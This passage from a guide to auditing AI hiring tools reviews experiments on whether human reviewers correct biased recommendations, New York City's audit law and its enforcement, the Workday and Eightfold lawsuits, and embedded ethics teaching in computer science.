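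Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the gaps in Lukk's study. For hiring, they could exclude a ranking penalty of 0.067 places against Black names, but only after collecting more data. They disclosed that they had decided to do so after seeing the first results. They could not exclude a penalty of that size in lending or triage. These margins test whether Lukk's findings carry over to another field. They don't show whether a smaller gap would be acceptable to an applicant, which an employer has to decide for itself.

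An equivalence test also bounds only the average gap, so gaps in opposite directions at different jobs can cancel out, as they can in a pooled outcome audit. The result applies only to the cue, model and instruction that the investigator used, so a null result for names doesn't rule out bias based on dialect or disability.

After the larger warehouse test, the investigator could fairly report that replacing distinctively White names with distinctively Black ones probably changed the share of applicants advanced by less than one percentage point on average. This finding covers only this job, this version of the model and this instruction. If the vendor replaces the model, she will have to run the test again.

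## Checking whether human reviewers correct the tool

A vendor whose tool fails a paired test can reply that the tool only advises and a person decides. In the survey experiment *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), adding a human decision raised a hiring process's appeal to job seekers about as much as cutting its error rate from 30% to 10%. But a reviewer protects applicants from a biased tool only by disagreeing with it in the right cases. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on recruitment systems, argues that a human reviewer is weak evidence of protection unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

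### How to test the reviewers

An investigator can run the test on invented applications, so that no real applicant loses a job to a recommendation she has rigged.

1. *Prepare equally good applicants from two groups.* She rotates the names, so that each résumé appears equally often under each group.
2. *Assign reviewers at random.* Some see no recommendations, some see neutral ones, and some see biased ones. The bias should favour one group for some reviewers and the other group for the rest, because people may resist one bias more than the other.
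3. *Keep the purpose quiet until the end.* Reviewers who know that the test is about bias may behave unusually well.
4. *Compare the choices.* The reviewers who see no recommendations reveal any bias that people bring themselves.

A simple measure of how far reviewers follow the tool is

pass-through = (change in reviewers' choices) / (change in recommendations).

Suppose 80% of recommendations favour White applicants in one version and 20% in the other, a difference of 60 points. If reviewers favour White applicants 65% of the time in the first version and 35% in the second, their choices differ by 30 points, so the pass-through is 30/60, or 0.5. It would be 0 if reviewers ignored the tool and 1 if they copied it.

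### An experiment with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a test of this kind with 528 people in the United States. (The lead author is Kyra Wilson, not the Wilson who inspected pymetrics.) The participants came from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research, and were not professional recruiters.

Each participant screened applicants for four openings. For each opening, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified applicants were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth applicant's résumé was for a different occupation, and the researchers threw out any trial in which a participant chose him, so every remaining choice favoured one group by two to one. All the applicants were men, and their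 names and club memberships indicated their race.

Participants saw no recommendations for the first opening. For the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. Severe bias meant recommending everyone from one group and nobody from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which real language models had favoured White applicants, or reversed those rates to favour the other group. Some participants screened for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, and others for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

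The table shows how often participants chose more White applicants than others, as estimated from 1,526 trials.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White applicants | about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
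| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

With severe bias, the pass-through was 0.81 for high-status jobs and 0.71 for low-status ones. With moderate bias, the kind the researchers had measured in real models, it was close to 1, so people reproduced the bias almost exactly. Three of the 16 comparisons against no recommendations or neutral ones weren't statistically significant, but the pattern is clear.

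The design probably makes people look more compliant than they would be in some real cases. The four qualified applicants were about equally good and the tool never recommended the unqualified one, so a participant lost nothing by taking its advice. Recruiters might resist more if the recommended applicant were visibly worse, and an investigator can test this by including some sets where that is the case.

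Asking reviewers whether the tool influenced them isn't a good substitute for the experiment. Participants who called the recommendations poor still shifted heavily towards non-White applicants for high-status jobs when the tool severely favoured those applicants. Participants who said the recommendations weren't important to their decisions changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it went against them. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. These analyses were exploratory, so the findings are tentative and need further testing.

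Taking an implicit association test before screening did seem to help. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status. Half the design had participants take it before screening, and the other half afterwards. People who took it first went against the stereotype about 13% more often, for example by picking Black applicants for high-status jobs. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports this as a 13% drop in bias. That is too firm, because although the order of the tasks significantly changed how job status affected choices, none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The effect also did not clearly depend on what the tool recommended, so taking the test first may have reduced people's own stereotyping rather than their reliance on the tool.

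### Tests with professionals and working recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The "applicants" were real people who had earlier played a game about trust or added up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

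A third of the professionals had no tool, a third had a "generic" tool that used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a third had a "fair" tool that ignored sex and nationality. The researchers told people which tool they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. To explain each recommendation, the screen also showed a plus or minus grade for every characteristic.

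The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the tool graded that person two points higher. Still, this was enough to change which sex they favoured, from women without a tool to neither sex with the fair tool and men with the discriminatory one.

These reviewers relied on the tool much less than those in the Wilson team's experiment. Both the people and the task were different, and the two experiments can't show which difference mattered. Applicants here differed visibly in education, income and interview score, which gave reviewers their own reasons for choosing. Both teams found that reviewers don't reliably remove a tool's bias. Gaudeul's team also found that using a fair tool doesn't remove reviewers' own bias. The professionals' preferences affected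 their choices about as much with a tool as without one.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters doing their normal work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each opening, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could check or skip the list, and then search the database themselves before contacting candidates. The study covers 58,765 openings between April 2023 and July 2025.

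For each stage, the researchers divided women's chance of selection by men's. In the openings where recruiters checked the list, automatically contacting the software's top choices would have given a ratio of 0.71. Among the people recruiters actually contacted from the list, the ratio was 0.79, so review closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. Including the people they found by searching raised the ratio to 0.85. When recruiters skipped the list and only searched, it was 0.81.

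Kaya and Bogers conclude that humans and AI together produce the fairest lists. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that review narrowed the gap, because recruiters chose which lists to check, often based on the job's industry or difficulty. The software's top choices were slightly more balanced for the openings recruiters checked than for openings overall, which suggests the jobs differed. The ratios also compare people with everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a month with more jobs for electricians would lower the ratios even if nobody discriminated.

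It is also unclear why review helped. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so they couldn't easily have set out to contact more women. They may have recognised good candidates whom the software underrated. The software had learned from earlier feedback, some of it given when recruiters could still see names and photographs.

### When overriding the tool makes hiring worse

When reviewers follow a biased tool too closely, telling them to override it more often may not improve hiring. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that, in one setting, managers who overrode a hiring test more often made worse hires. The study covered 15 firms that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked.

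Workers hired after a site adopted the test stayed about 25% longer, a useful gain for firms where the median worker left after 99 days. The researchers then studied 445 managers to see what happened when they overruled its results.

Each pairing of a hired applicant with an unhired applicant of a better colour counted as one *exception*. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires two greens, a yellow and a red, leaving three greens, two yellows and a red unhired. The yellow hire passed over three greens, and the red hire passed over three greens and two yellows, which makes eight exceptions. Hiring both reds and two yellows would have produced the maximum, 22. The manager's exception rate is 8/22, or 36%. Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers who had many green applicants and managers who had few.

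The average exception rate was 22%. Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, workers stayed about 6% less time when the exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Hoffman and colleagues also compared reds hired as exceptions with greens whom the same manager had first passed over and then hired in a later month. The greens stayed roughly 14% longer. Exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive people either, though the firms supplied output figures for only a quarter of the workers.

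So these managers were often wrong when they overruled the test, whether through prejudice or overconfidence in an interview. But the researchers didn't assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. They also couldn't see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look as if she had ignored the test. The jobs were also simple, and a manager's private knowledge may be more useful in complex work.

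The study measured how long people stayed, not whether the test or the managers treated groups fairly. It is a good reason not to count overrides as a sign of quality, but it doesn't justify following a tool that nobody has validated. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* likewise warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better.

### Explanations, hidden scores and training

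An explanation might help a reviewer notice a bad recommendation, or it might just persuade her to accept it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this with 752 online participants who played hiring managers. The AI had each applicant's education and experience. In the second half of the experiment, participants also saw a personality-fit rating, which counted for more than either, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it.

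With the extra information, participants should have overruled the AI more often, and they did. But those who saw its reasoning agreed with it about 81% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw only its recommendation. The extra information raised accuracy by 18.2% without the reasoning, 16.2% with a short version and 15.0% with a long one. The loss is modest, but it is the opposite of what an employer wants if it relies on explanations to make reviewers more critical. The experiment didn't involve group bias or professional recruiters.

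A common suggestion is to show reviewers the recommendation only after they have made their own decision. Everyone in this experiment did decide before seeing the AI's advice, and its reasoning still swayed them. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiment doesn't show whether the delay helped. An employer can test this by showing the recommendation immediately to a random half of its reviewers and only after a first decision to the rest. Logging both decisions from the second group also shows when reviewers changed their minds after seeing the recommendation.

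An employer can also hide the score completely from a random half of its recruiters and compare the shortlists. Hiding it from everyone permanently would deprive recruiters of useful information if the score is informative. In *Better Together* (2025), adding AI ratings of interviews improved predictions about candidates, and the improvement was more than twice as large for junior candidates, whose résumés contain less information, as for others. That is a reason to use the ratings, but better predictions on average don't show that recruiters would catch a biased rating.

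Experience isn't a dependable safeguard. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, an effect he called "falling asleep at the wheel." The professionals whom Gaudeul's team interviewed asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that employers train recruiters on when to override a system and on its known biases. Training on specific biases seems more promising than general warnings, since Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people relied less on a tool once they noticed that it was biased. Employers should still repeat the reviewer test afterward, because training can change what people say about a tool without changing whom they choose.

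### What an auditor should record

To check past decisions, an auditor needs a log that links each of the tool's recommendations to what the reviewer did. The basic entries are the applicant's group, the recommendation, whether anyone opened the application, how long they spent on it, and the final decision. The log should also include the reviewer's reason for any override and whether a preferred applicant turned down an offer, which Hoffman's team couldn't see.

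Overrides go in two directions, so the auditor should count them separately. Suppose the warehouse's records look like this:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommended by the tool | 500 | 400 |
| Recommended, but turned down by a recruiter | 100 | 80 |
| Rejected by the tool | 500 | 600 |
| Rejected, but read by a recruiter | 50 | 60 |
| Rejected, but advanced by a recruiter | 10 | 12 |
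| Advanced in the end | 410 | 332 |

Reviewers who treat groups equally mostly preserve a gap that the tool has already created. The recruiters overrode the tool 202 times, and they treated men and women alike, turning down 20% of the recommended applicants in each group and advancing 20% of the rejected ones they read. The impact ratio rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

The main reason is that recruiters read only a tenth of the rejected applications. If they had read them all and advanced the same 20%, 500 men and 440 women would have gone forward, a ratio of 0.88. The share of rejected applications that recruiters read therefore limits how much even a careful reviewer can correct.

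Auditors need a strict definition of what counts as reviewing a candidate. Jobindex logged separately whether a recruiter had seen a candidate's summary, clicked on it and contacted the person. On average, recruiters saw 106 summaries per opening but clicked on only 24. An auditor who counted every summary seen as a review would greatly overstate how many candidates had been reviewed.

Auditors can also check how long recruiters spend on each application. If recruiters typically spend 90 seconds on an applicant the tool recommended and four seconds on one it rejected, they are probably confirming the rejections without considering them. Auditors should compare the times by demographic group and use medians, since one application left open over lunch can distort an average. A long reading time doesn't prove independent judgment, because the recruiter may have spent it looking for reasons to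 agree with the tool.

The auditor can then randomly pick 100 rejected applications that no one read, mix them with 100 recommended ones and ask recruiters to judge them all without seeing the tool's recommendations. If the recruiters would interview 60 of the recommended applicants and 50 of the rejected ones, the tool is turning away many people the warehouse's own recruiters would have interviewed.

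## Bias audits required by law, and lawsuits

Employers can run all of these checks voluntarily, but they rarely publish the results. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software and began enforcing the requirement in July 2023.

### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to screen applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed the definition of such a tool in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

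Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs or their weights. The law therefore probably doesn't cover the warehouse's filter against six-month gaps, because a person wrote it. It probably doesn't cover age cutoffs like those alleged against iTutorGroup either.

For the law to apply, the employer must also rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If the warehouse gives a model's score 40% of the weight and experience and an interview 30% each, the law applies. If it gives each a third, the law doesn't apply, though the score would still determine the outcome in many cases.

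An employer can also say that its recruiters make the decisions and treat the score as a minor factor. It may tell them to do this, but participants in the Wilson team's experiment mostly followed the recommendations, even though they were free to ignore them. A log of recommendations and decisions would show how much weight recruiters give the score, but the law doesn't require one.

New York City's law doesn't cover tools that find people before they apply, such as by scanning a résumé bank or inviting applications, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

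For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. Requiring the combinations goes further than the federal guidance. The auditor must also report how many people had no recorded sex or race, and may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

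Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. The rule includes a made-up audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", in which the impact ratio is 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance might explain their result. But even with thousands of applicants, an employer could post those numbers and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Discrimination law would still apply, and a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces it.

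Employers must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. An applicant may ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't require vendors to have their tools audited.

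### How the median can hide a gap

For tools that only give scores, the rule requires auditors to calculate a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Few employers interview half their applicants, so the median is often far from the cutoff for getting an interview.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the warehouse, which interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

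| | Group one | Group two | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| In the top 20 | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.33 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, even though people in group one are three times as likely to get an interview. That gap is statistically significant (*z* ≈ 2.4).

Comparing scores with the median can also show a disparity when the groups advance at the same rate. Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 from group one and 40 from group two score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.67. But if the employer rejects only the 20 lowest scorers, ten from each group, 90% of each group advances.

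The median does have some advantages. It works for tools with no fixed cutoff, and it divides the sample evenly, so the result depends less on a few people than a comparison of the top 20 would. An auditor could easily report the ratio at the median alongside the ratio at the employer's real cutoff. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores.

### What the published audits contain

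Gerchick's team, which included researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so six people spent hundreds of hours searching. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

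About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rule allows when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. The city set no standards for test data, and some of it was useless. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. With enough made-up applicants, random scores will produce nearly equal rates for every group, however biased the real tool is.

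Historical data has a different problem, because auditors may pool records from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide a gap at one employer. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or hasn't used the tool before. Suppose the warehouse supplies 200 of 50,000 applications, and men and women each submit half of both totals. At the warehouse the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.40. If it advances half of each sex everywhere else, the pooled ratio is 0.998. The pymetrics records showed that pooling can also hide gaps among real applicants.

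Different employers sometimes posted the same results. Gerchick and colleagues think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on HireVue tools probably came partly from the same analyses. This can be legal, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit is about JetBlue.

Race or sex was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several it was missing for most of them. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's selection rate must lie between

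*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

The lower limit assumes that all applicants whose group is unknown belong to this group and were rejected, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and advanced. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 Black applicants, the highest rate for any group is 50%, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.90, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.60 (45/150 divided by 0.5) or as high as 1.27.

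By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how often the unknown applicants advanced, but the law doesn't require this. The city also forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex.

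In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In an earlier study of 13 reports, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. Those reports had about 30 ratios each, so the other 4% still averages slightly more than one low ratio per report. With that many comparisons, some between very small groups, a single low ratio is a reason to look further rather than proof of bias.

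Companies sometimes claimed much more than their audits could support. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, but the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

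### Why so few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers a few months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The study doesn't show that the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report that the students could find were breaking the law. An employer might not use an automated hiring tool, or it might have decided that its tool didn't carry enough weight in hiring decisions for the law to cover it. It might also have sent its notices by email or hidden its report in a part of the site that the students missed.

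The researchers called this *null compliance*. An outsider can confirm that some employers comply but can't tell whether the rest are violating the law.

Employers also have a reason not to publish poor results. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, while a published disparity could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. An employer with poor results may therefore decide that its tool isn't covered, or carry out an audit and not post it. If many do this, the published audits will make hiring tools look better than they generally are. The researchers suggest that employers' discretion may help explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

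### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective". The city had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. None has been proved, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments.

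The city relied on complaints, which often failed to reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law, so it benefits when employers expect stricter enforcement.

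A low number of complaints would be weak evidence of compliance even if the hotline worked, because applicants who get no notice usually don't know that software scored them.

The agency's commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. In its reply to the Comptroller, the agency said there was no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found, or to set up a way to look for others without waiting for complaints.

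Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the employment decision tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine plans to regulate AI mainly by enforcing existing laws.

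This removes part of the old excuse about resources. But the agency is also pursuing hidden fees, subscriptions and personalised pricing, and may not put hiring audits first. Gerchick and colleagues had recommended collecting the published audits in one place. The agency's web page on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains how to complain but doesn't do this. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

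### Mobley v. Workday

Lawsuits can reveal more than published summaries because a court can order a company to hand over its records. The most closely watched case is against Workday, whose software many employers use to receive and screen applications. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him, alleging that its tools had discriminated against him and others because of race, age and disability.

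Workday replied that it wasn't his employer. It won at first, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the case could continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Under that theory, a vendor may be directly liable if employers delegate the rejection of applicants to its software. Lin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she decided only whether the alleged facts, if true, would violate the law.

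On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* (2025). People in a similar position must opt in to join a collective action. The certification was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could present evidence later. In July 2025, Lin refused to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a company Workday bought after the suit began, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday’s Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025).

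Three more plaintiffs joined, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. But at a hearing in January 2026, the judge said evidence suggested that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's running list of reports on the case.

Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. HR Dive reports that Lin rejected the argument in March 2026. The question matters for hiring software because older applicants seldom have evidence that anyone meant to exclude them. In the same order, Lin dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again.

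They did, and on June 22, 2026, Lin let both kinds of claim proceed. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, the plaintiffs had now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin held that California law can cover what a company does there even if the applicant lives elsewhere. She also held that a vendor can be liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customer is liable.

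In the revived disability claim, a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer alleges that hiring algorithms can detect illness through proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. She did not decide whether the claim was true. In July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was finished.

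These rulings settle who can sue, under which laws and on whose behalf, but none finds that Workday's tools discriminate. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must still show that the tools disadvantaged a protected group.

Some of the best evidence may stay secret. Law360 reports that on June 1, 2026, a judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. A reasonable argument for the ruling is that companies might stop testing if they had to give the results to their opponents. But the plaintiffs will have to look for a disparity in other records.

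### Kistler v. Eightfold

According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* argue that scoring applicants makes a vendor subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Their claim does not involve group disparities. The Act is a federal law covering companies that compile reports on people, such as background checks, for employers and others. It lets people see what is in their file and dispute mistakes.

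If the argument succeeds, an applicant could bring a claim because she never got to see or correct the information used to score her, without having to show that the software treats a whole group worse. That would help someone whose résumé a parser had misread more than someone whom a biased model had scored from accurate information. So far the argument is a legal theory, and it doesn't establish that Eightfold's scores are biased or wrong.

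### The federal government's retreat

The EEOC supported Mobley in court when he was fighting Workday's early motions. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. Bloomberg Government notes that the EEOC also deleted the guidance on hiring algorithms that it had cited in Mobley's support. In 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion against the federal Guidelines on selection procedures, and the EEOC moved to rescind them.

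Supporters of the retreat argue that civil rights law should protect individuals from unequal treatment, not guarantee groups equal results. They share the Office's worry that employers will consider race in hiring to avoid liability, which would itself be discrimination.

On the other side, Burrows argues that disparate-impact law protects qualified workers of every background. She adds that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain.

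Her last point is especially strong for models that learn from data. Nobody at Amazon decided to penalise the word "women's". If the law required proof of intent, applicants marked down by such a model would usually have a case only if somebody had noticed the problem and kept using the model anyway.

The Mobley case has continued without the EEOC's help. But an agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually has only a rejection email. The Mobley plaintiffs have spent more than three years on questions that come before any finding of discrimination.

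### State and European rules

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on January 1, 2026. They require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and forbid discriminatory uses of it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Unlike New York City's law, the amendments make a discriminatory result itself a violation. They also forbid using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups.

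In California, regulations that took effect on October 1, 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. Employers must keep the data from these systems for at least four years, which helps anyone who later runs an outcome audit. The regulations don't require a yearly published audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. A separate bill, SB 947, was awaiting the governor's signature when Mills wrote about it. It concerns firing and discipline, so it wouldn't change how employers screen applicants.

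Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It required developers and users of high-risk AI, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users to assess a system's impact. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026, after businesses objected to the burden, and debate about rewriting the law continued. Employers in Colorado should check the current statute rather than rely on a summary of the 2024 version.

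The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Before selling such a system, the developer must examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. New York's audit, by contrast, mostly measures results. A developer can usually assess its own hiring system, so the Act doesn't guarantee an independent check. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Many guides still give the original date rather than the amended timetable.

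## Teaching students to see the values in a design

A legal audit examines a finished tool. Some universities try to reach the builders earlier by adding short ethics lessons to programming courses. Each lesson, or *module*, usually takes one or two class sessions. A philosopher often teaches it, alone or with the computer scientist who runs the course, and students apply the ideas to the course's technical material. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program made the approach well known, and Stanford, MIT and Toronto have versions of it.

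Kopec, Magnani and colleagues explain in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* that computing degrees rarely have room for another full course, and that students often consider a separate ethics course irrelevant. In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) cites one review in which 33% of 250 degree programs required a separate ethics course and another in which 55% of 100 US programs required some ethics teaching, whether separate or embedded.

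### Georgetown: a hiring model in six stages

Mark Hanin, a researcher at Georgetown's Ethics Lab, and Catie Chang designed a workshop on hiring for Chang's machine learning class at Vanderbilt University. According to Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Probing the Biases and Ethics of Machine Learning*, students had to work out how bias could enter Amazon's abandoned recruiting program at each stage of its design, and what the developers could do about it. They used an account of the case and, in small groups, filled in a worksheet that divided the work into six stages. The class ended with students' own questions about readings on AI in criminal justice, healthcare and other areas.

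A teacher could use the six stages with questions and answers like these:

| Stage | Question | Part of a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What should the model predict? | "Resembles past applicants" and "will do the job well" are different targets, so we would ask which one Amazon used. |
| Data | Whose records does it learn from? | Most of the résumés came from men. Adding women's résumés helps only if the earlier decisions about them were fair. |
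| Features | Which facts may it use? | Removing the word "women's" leaves other clues, such as the verbs men use more often. |
| Training and testing | How would we notice a problem? | Score the same résumé with and without "women's". |
| Output and interface | What does the recruiter see? | Show more than one number, and say what it measures. |
| Performance measures | What counts as success? | Agreement with past decisions rewards a model for copying them. |

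The interface answer resembles one from the workshop, where a group wrote, "It's important to output more than just a single hire/no hire number". In a good worksheet, the student identifies a decision, the people it disadvantages and something a developer could have done instead, rather than writing "the data was biased" in every box.

A drawback of the Amazon case is that students know from the start that the tool went wrong. An exercise in Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Students Discuss Algorithm Design* avoids this by having pairs design a tool for the university's own admissions office. They choose its objective, how much it decides, which facts about applicants it uses and how to rank them. Students disagreed about values before anyone had mentioned data. Some wanted to shorten the list of applicants, others to give rejected applicants a second look, and others to find the strongest candidates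 in each region or demographic group.

### Harvard: whether technology is a neutral mirror

Megan Entwistle's module for a graduate course in human-computer interaction takes up a defence close to the one that blames biased data. If a system only reflects its users' prejudices back at them, is it morally neutral? Entwistle, in *Stereotypes, Reflection and Transparency*, describes the 2022 class, for which students read a paper of design guidelines, a philosophical paper on stereotypes by Erin Beeghly, and the first chapter of Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. The 75-minute session goes roughly like this:

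1. The class discusses whether particular products break a guideline against reinforcing unfair stereotypes. One is ElliQ, a voice assistant for older people living at home, which has a female voice by default. Some students thought this matched what users find comforting. Others thought it would strengthen the association between women and caring jobs.
2. The teacher introduces *stereotype threat*, the idea that reminding people of a stereotype about their group can itself harm them. Small groups think of a technology that might do this. Psychologists dispute how large the effect is, so a teacher should present it as a possible mechanism.
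3. The class asks whose attitudes the "mirror" reflects: this user's, the majority's, or those of people in power.
4. The teacher presents Noble's argument that commercial pressures pushed racist and sexist pages up Google's results, whatever users themselves believed.
5. The class considers whether making systems more transparent would help.

For homework, each student writes a paragraph on whether their own project reflects, reinforces or reduces social bias, or has no bearing on it. For a search tool that learns from recruiters' clicks, a good paragraph might read: "At first the tool reflects recruiters' habits. Then it shows them fewer women, they click on fewer women, and it learns from those clicks, so it reinforces their habits. I would put some candidates in random positions and have the tool learn only from clicks on those candidates, though recruiters would see some weaker candidates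 near the top."

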